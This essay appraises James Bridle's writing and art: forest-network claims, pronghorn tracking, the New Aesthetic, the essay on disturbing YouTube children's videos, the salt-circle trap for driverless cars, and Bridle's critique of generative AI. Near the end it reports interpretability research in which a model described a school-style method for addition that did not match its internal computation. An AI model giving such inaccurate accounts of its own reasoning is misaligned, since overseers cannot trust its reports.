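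In 2010 Kevin Beiler, Simard and colleagues used DNA to identify individual fungi on the roots of Douglas firs in a plot thirty metres square, and their map linked one old tree to forty-seven others. The map is strong evidence that the same fungus lived on many trees, but it doesn't show that the threads between them were intact when the samples were taken, or that anything useful passed along them.

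Bridle went well beyond this in the conversation with Vaughan-Lee, saying that trees and fungi are "communicating at all times" and that people could see this only after building the internet had led mathematicians to a new theory of networks. Bridle described the internet as a "scale-free network" whose nodes all have roughly equal weight, but the term means nearly the opposite. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have a huge number of connections and most nodes have very few. Beiler's team described the firs in the same way, which counts against using the forest as a model of equality.

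*Ways of Being* calls the internet's help in understanding forests "a gift from the technological to the ecological". If Karst and her colleagues are right, the image of a web also encouraged people to believe more than the fieldwork had found, which is very close to what Bridle elsewhere calls computational thinking.

Much of the book would stand even if both sets of findings did not hold up. Its discussions of octopuses, gibbons and Neanderthal ancestry don't depend on them, and nobody in the dispute doubts that fungi trade soil nutrients for sugars with the plants whose roots they inhabit. The book would lose its claim that plants learn and its picture of the forest as a community whose members look after one another. Bridle's ethics would survive, because it never required people to understand other beings before respecting them. On that principle, a mimosa deserves care whether or not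 it remembers being dropped, so it isn't obvious why the argument needed plant intelligence at all.

### Do the pronghorn vote?

In the last chapter of *Ways of Being*, Bridle turns to politics and describes an "internet of animals", in which researchers fit wild animals with tracking devices and follow them by satellite. In the 1990s, a tracker showed a wolf called Pluie roaming over more than 100,000 square kilometres, much farther than expected. Bridle's main political example is the pronghorn, a fast, antelope-like animal that migrates through western Wyoming and has to cross a highway at Trappers Point. The Nation reports that planners studied GPS data from hundreds of pronghorn before choosing where to build a bridge for them. Bridle writes that such animals "are voting with their feet", and that people are "finally listening to them".

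There is some evidence for this. Wyoming's transport department finished two overpasses and six underpasses in the area in 2012, and Hall Sawyer and colleagues counted the animals using them over the next three years. Pronghorn used the overpasses for about nine in ten of their crossings, while most mule deer used the underpasses. Collisions with vehicles fell by about 80 per cent. Someone planning for "wildlife" in general might have built only underpasses, which are cheaper, and most pronghorn would probably have been reluctant to use them. People could not have settled this design question without observing the animals.

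Voters, though, can reject what the authorities propose, and the pronghorn had no choice about the highway. They were following a route where, archaeologists have found, people were already hunting them about 6,000 years ago. Officials decided that the animals' movements should count and paid for the bridges, which also helped drivers avoid collisions. Sawyer and colleagues later used GPS collars to study pronghorn around the gas fields in the same region, and found that they increasingly avoided the wells on their winter range. If crossing a bridge is a vote for it, this was a vote against the gas field, which continued producing anyway. Pluie's tracks inspired a campaign to connect reserves from Yellowstone to the Yukon, but a hunter legally shot her in 1995.

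Bridle has a better idea about who should decide. The book praises Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which ninety-nine strangers deliberated on hard questions and recommended a referendum on abortion. Abortion became legal two years later. An assembly chosen by lot could examine the pronghorn's tracks and consider the gas field as well as the bridge. People would still be speaking for the animals, but a transport department would no longer be the only body hearing them.

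### Who controls the sensors?

The Nation asked whether putting computers into every part of nature would turn the living world into one more instrument. The novelist Thalia Field had raised a similar worry before the book came out. In Engadget's *Inside the animal internet* (2018), she said that all life was already "in a kind of surveillance state" and that something crucial is lost there. Steven Cooke and colleagues warned of a practical danger in 2017, that poachers could exploit tracking data, and described how officials in Western Australia had used signals from tagged sharks to find and kill them.

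Evans (2023) asked Bridle about governance. Bridle called the internet of animals "a form of suffrage" and suggested extending the European Union's right to be forgotten to other species. Bridle said people should stop monitoring once they know what they need to know, erase the data and withdraw from large areas of land. Bridle conceded that nobody can avoid "some level of use and power" in dealing with other species, but argued that people already intervene in nature on an industrial scale, so they may as well try to do it better.

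Erasing the data is a serious answer to the sharks' problem, but it is hard to reconcile with Bridle's general rules for technology. Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that technology should be decentralised, so that its power and the knowledge of how it works are spread widely, and gave open-source software as an example. Open location data would help poachers find the sharks. Somebody has to keep the data secret and somebody has to check that they later delete it, and both jobs call for the kind of trusted central authority that Bridle wants to do without.

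Bridle also wants machines to be legible. One example is the MONIAC, a computer the size of a large refrigerator that modelled the British economy with water running through pipes into tanks with labels such as savings and tax. Anyone can see how it works by looking at it. But they are seeing the economic theory that its designer built into the pipes, and they can't tell from watching the water whether the theory is true. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer made a similar point about a scale model of San Francisco Bay that Bridle admires. Shrinking a bay to the size of a football field loses some of its complexity, and Bridle doesn't discuss why engineers eventually moved the calculations to a supercomputer.

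The optimism of *Ways of Being* answers only some of the critics of *New Dark Age*. For readers who had found the earlier book hopeless, it offers examples such as bridges, assemblies and water computers. Bridle also told Vaughan-Lee that learning to wire up solar panels had restored a sense of being able to act. The book offers much less to those who had asked who owns the infrastructure. When proto.life asked how these ideas could reach places like Epirus, where the oil company was prospecting, Bridle spoke of political change and education and said there was "no simple answer". The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer doubted that the book would persuade people with real power to change course.

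ICARUS, a large tracking project led by the German biologist Martin Wikelski, depended on cooperation between Germany and Russia. It followed small tagged animals through an antenna on the Russian part of the International Space Station. The two countries ended their cooperation after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the data stopped arriving before *Ways of Being* came out in Britain that April.

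## Bridle's influence on art and criticism of AI

People call a writer influential when many readers have heard of them, when other authors cite them, or when others would have made or argued something different without them. Evidence that a writer changed others' work is the strongest but the hardest to find, since two people can reach the same idea separately. Bridle certainly has an audience, as the 2018 TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* has had more than 7.8 million views, but that count doesn't measure what anyone did after watching.

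### The New Aesthetic

As Bridle recounts in *The New Aesthetic* (2011), the project began with a blog post about a collection of images. Bridle was tired of old dreams about jetpacks and wanted people to see "the technologies we actually have with a new wonder". The collection continued on the blogging site Tumblr and included drone photographs, digital glitches and solid objects that looked pixelated.

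In March 2012 Bridle organised a panel on the "New Aesthetic", Bridle's own phrase, at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas. The panel inspired the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling to write a long essay for *Wired*, which Boing Boing's *Bruce Sterling's critique and love note to "the New Aesthetic"* (2012) described as part critique and part "mash-note". According to The Creators Project, the debate had barely begun before Sterling's essay, which prompted dozens of responses within about a month.

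People disagreed about what the images revealed. Greg Borenstein, whom Infovore (2012) quoted with approval, saw the New Aesthetic as an attempt to picture the inner lives of machines and how they "imagine us". A reader replied that machines don't imagine us, and that this was one of Sterling's main points. For example, a camera that draws a box around a face has only matched a pattern of light and dark, and may also draw a box around a face on a poster.

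Scholars also took up the term. In *Abduction Aesthetic*, Berry (2012) described a style that "revels in seeing the grain of computation" and connected it to how computer models are imposed on reality. Berry and several colleagues then wrote a short book about it. In 2013 the theorist Michael Betancourt used the New Aesthetic to argue that machines, which Marx had described as dependent on human control, were starting to replace human labour altogether. Berry was already writing about patterns and computation, but the label gave these scholars a shared topic to debate.

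The most common complaint about the New Aesthetic was vagueness. Domus (2012) noted that Bridle had started by raising a question, without a manifesto. The arts organisation Furtherfield asked, in an article that a reader shared in Rhizome's *The Banality of The New Aesthetic* (2012), whether this was a movement or just "a bunch of like-minded individuals" calling it one. Bruce Sterling was more generous in Boing Boing's *David Cox interviews Bruce Sterling about the significance, lifecycle and future* (2012), where he suspected that Bridle had done more analysis than they let on but preferred writing to being the movement's public visionary.

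Bridle replied in a 2013 essay that the project had always been about the politics of networked technology, not how things looked. But the label covered both pixelated cushions and military drones, which made it easy to use for selling products like the cushions. This helps explain how others could take it over, as ArtReview complained they had.

There is less evidence that the New Aesthetic changed what artists made. Bridle's gallery, NOME, credits it in *James Bridle* with inspiring artistic responses across several disciplines, but a gallery has an interest in presenting its artist as important. Some of the best-known examples are also older than the label. In 2010, a year before Bridle's post, for instance, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up that hides a face from detection software.

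### The YouTube essay

Bridle's *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017) claimed that some combination of people and machines was using YouTube to frighten and abuse children "automatically and at scale". The makers of children's videos earn advertising money from views, so when a subject becomes popular, they add its name to a string of other popular search terms to get YouTube to list or play their version alongside the original. Bridle found at least 17 million versions of the "Finger Family" nursery rhyme. In one of them, the heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* float onto the wrong bodies while a girl from another film cries at each mismatch. In a much nastier video, a dentist tortures the cartoon character Peppa Pig.

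The *New York Times* had just treated such videos as a failure of moderation. Bridle thought this overlooked how search, recommendation and advertising together rewarded anyone who produced endless variations, including human performers. "Even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine," Bridle wrote. Bridle admitted that outsiders couldn't tell how much of the production was automated, yet also wrote that one video's title "alone confirms its automated provenance". The title doesn't confirm this, because a person can also paste together a list of keywords.

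Journalists had been complaining about the clips for some time before Bridle's essay. Engadget (2017) had reported on them earlier in the year, and in August YouTube had stopped creators from earning advertising money on videos that misused family characters. A few days after the essay, YouTube announced that it would restrict flagged videos of this kind to adults. Tubefilter's *YouTube Vows To Crack Down On Inappropriate Videos Aimed At Children* credited the *Times* and Bridle with drawing attention to the problem, but also reported YouTube's statement that it had planned the change before the recent coverage.

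Later in November, Wright (2017) announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that YouTube had closed more than fifty channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. Time attributed the new pressure to BuzzFeed, the *New York Times* and Bridle. In *YouTube Is Hiring Hundreds of People*, Chan (2017) reported that advertisers were also leaving and that YouTube had promised to have more than 10,000 people policing the site in 2018. Bridle was one prominent critic among several, and losing advertisers probably worried YouTube more than any essay did.

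YouTube's reforms also followed the approach Bridle had criticised. The company hired reviewers, removed videos and restricted advertising, but kept the system that rewards whatever gets watched. Google, which owns YouTube, had Bridle speak at its SPAN event in Helsinki a year later, according to Bridle's list of talks.

In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues later measured how common the videos were. They labelled 4,797 videos by hand and judged 929 of them disturbing, meaning that they targeted children under six but contained things like sexual hints, abuse or frightening scenes. These figures don't give a rate for YouTube as a whole, because the team had searched for such videos using keywords from a Reddit forum about them. The team then trained a program to recognise unsuitable videos. It was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and it flagged 1.1 per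 cent of about 233,000 videos connected with the forum's keywords and about 0.5 per cent of 155,000 other children's videos.

These rates are rough. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless video in a hundred, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 1.1 per cent. The program may also have missed disturbing videos.

The team also simulated a toddler who starts from an innocent search, such as "Peppa Pig", and clicks on recommendations at random. The simulated child had a 3.5 per cent chance of reaching an unsuitable video within ten clicks. That is low for one sitting, but if a child did this once a day, with the same independent risk each time, the chance over a month would be about two in three. However, the study gives little support to the idea that YouTube trapped children among such videos. In the set connected with the forum's keywords, unsuitable videos were about five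 times as likely as suitable ones to lead to another unsuitable video, but around 97 per cent of their recommendations were still suitable.

By May 2019, only 20.5 per cent of the disturbing videos in the hand-labelled sample had been removed. When Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) checked the same videos in mid-2021 for *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, they found almost 60 per cent still online. Some may have stayed up because YouTube disagreed with the labels, since even Papadamou and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately about what counted as disturbing. Their results support Bridle's warning that recommendations could lead children to such videos, but they did not measure how much of the production was automated, the subject of Bridle's most original claim.

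The essay led other people to think about that claim. Five years before ChatGPT was released, the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at an American university, used the essay to ask whether computers would overwhelm people with the volume of what they produce.

### *Autonomous Trap 001* and the art world

Bridle's best-known artwork about AI, *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017), is a photograph of a car inside two rings of salt near Mount Parnassus in Greece. The rings mimic road markings. Where a solid line runs beside a dashed one, drivers may cross only from the dashed side. The outer ring is dashed and the inner one is solid, so a self-driving car that obeys road markings can enter but can't leave.

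Bridle's trap for driverless cars is a pattern of lines drawn in salt. A human driver would see the salt and drive over it, but the car follows its rule about lines regardless of who drew them or why. Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001* presents the work as a way of imagining AI free from corporate power, and Bridle wrote their own driving software and released the code. The trap illustrates systemic literacy well, because someone who has never seen a carmaker's code can still stop its car by knowing which rules it follows. It is less convincing as a test of driverless cars, since Vice reported that Bridle was still trying to build one when they made the piece.

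In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The tactic closely resembles Bridle's, but anyone who had watched the taxis stop for obstacles could have thought of it without borrowing from an artwork.

Several institutions have shown *Autonomous Trap 001*, including ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. An Italian science-studies journal put the trap on its cover and explained how it worked in *Cover's comment*. Bridle has continued to exhibit, and NOME (2025) lists group shows that year at the Venice Architecture Biennale and in Prague, Berlin and Barcelona.

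Bridle has also promoted other artists. In 2018 they curated *Agency* at the NOME gallery in Berlin, an exhibition about surveillance, climate change, conspiracy theories and corporate greed. Its seven artists included Suzanne Treister, Ingrid Burrington and Anna Ridler, who trains neural networks on material she has made herself.

Ridler's later work shows how hard it is to trace influence, even between people who have worked together. Right Click Save's *The New Institutions* (2026) describes her commission for Oxford University about John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century scholar who tried to invent a language that would classify everything. Ridler thinks no such system can succeed, because some things will always fall outside it. Bridle makes nearly the same argument in *Ways of Being*. But Ridler traces the idea through Wilkins and the writer Jorge Luis Borges, and says she has been interested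 in classification and AI for over a decade, so she was working on it before Bridle's exhibition. It seems more likely that Bridle chose an artist with similar interests than that Bridle gave her the idea.

The curator Valentino Catricalà gives Bridle the clearest recent credit in the same issue of Right Click Save, placing the New Aesthetic in a history of how technology entered contemporary art. Catricalà adds that the art world went on treating technology as secondary for years, which suggests that Bridle named the change early but did not get museums to follow.

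Other well-known artists and critics have concerns similar to Bridle's but developed them separately, and are not necessarily Bridle's followers. The German artist Hito Steyerl published her essay on low-quality digital images in 2009, before the New Aesthetic existed. Trevor Paglen was photographing secret military sites in the 2000s. *Artist Trevor Paglen's new book offers timely take on technology's hijacking* (Hackworth, 2026) reviews his new essay collection, which is about how two technological revolutions changed people's relationship to images. Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler published a map of the minerals, labour and data behind an Amazon Echo speaker in 2018, within months of *New Dark Age*.

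The Bristol arts centre Watershed may offer a better example of Bridle's influence. Watershed's *Other Minds Guest Talk* advertised a talk by Bridle on connections with the centre's "More Than AI Sandbox" programme. The programme's name recalls the phrase "more-than-human", but the philosopher David Abram used that phrase long before Bridle. The talk was also meant to draw on themes already emerging from the programme.

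In 2024 the Schelling Architecture Foundation in Germany chose Bridle to receive its €10,000 architecture theory prize for *Ways of Being*. It then withdrew the prize because Bridle had signed an open letter pledging to boycott Israeli cultural institutions that the signatories considered complicit in the oppression of Palestinians.

### Generative AI

Bridle returned to AI in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, with an afterword to *New Dark Age* and a *Guardian* essay called "The stupidity of AI". Bridle argued that image generators such as DALL-E depend on the "wholesale appropriation of existing images", a phrase Powell quotes. The essay also called ChatGPT inherently stupid because it can imitate how language sounds but has no relation to reality. Bridle feared that people who treated it as knowledgeable would fill the public record with its made-up claims.

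The fear was reasonable, because chatbots did state falsehoods fluently and sometimes still do. But later results count against the claim about ability. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a computer can check these proofs line by line, so they can't pass just by sounding right. Models that write software also run it and use the error messages to correct their mistakes, so their work is tested against something beyond their own sentences.

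Calling ChatGPT stupid is also hard to reconcile with *Ways of Being*. Bridle told proto.life that a chair is intelligent because intelligence lies in relationships. If so, it is odd to deny intelligence to a program that millions of people talk to. Bridle could reply that ChatGPT's relationships are bad ones, built for a company's benefit, but that is an objection to how people made the program and what they use it for, and it would apply equally if the program were brilliant.

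Bridle's claim that AI is "ultimately inscrutable" has to be tested differently, because even a very capable machine could be impossible to understand. Leo Hollis, Bridle's editor, put the claim more strongly when introducing the new edition of *New Dark Age*: "We will never fathom what a machine is learning." Researchers have since worked out some of what models learn. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

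The same research shows that much remains hidden. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another, but when the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It would therefore be fair to call the model mostly opaque for now, but "ultimately inscrutable" is too strong.

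But Anthropic's researchers could look inside the model because they worked for the company that owned it. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her drawings usually doesn't have that access, and better research does little to change this. Bridle's idea of opacity always included this kind of secrecy as well as complexity.

Improvements in AI's abilities also do not answer the charge of appropriation. *New Dark Age* made this charge in 2023, and artists were still making it two years later, when Christie's held its first auction of AI art. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) recounts an open letter that accused the auction of encouraging AI companies' "mass theft of human artists' work". One lot was an AI-generated picture that a group of British painters had copied by hand, which comes close to Bridle's remark about people impersonating machines.

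In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If the ruling is right, some of what Bridle calls appropriation is legal, but Bridle also has a moral objection, that companies are taking a common culture and selling it back to the people who made it.

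Bridle's preferred alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It built speech-recognition software for the Māori language from recordings that speakers volunteered, and kept control of the data so that the benefits would go to Māori. This answers the question of ownership more definitely than anything in *New Dark Age*, though the approach is easier to copy for a single language than for a model trained on most of the internet.

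Bridle's contact with policymaking looks slight. Nesta, a British innovation charity, invited them to discuss *Ways of Being*, and the Brussels economic institute Bruegel has a profile page titled *James Bridle*. Both show that policy organisations have noticed Bridle, but neither connects the books to a particular policy. Technical research on opacity also has its own history. In 2017, the year before *New Dark Age* came out, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google were already publishing pictures of what individual parts of a neural network respond to.
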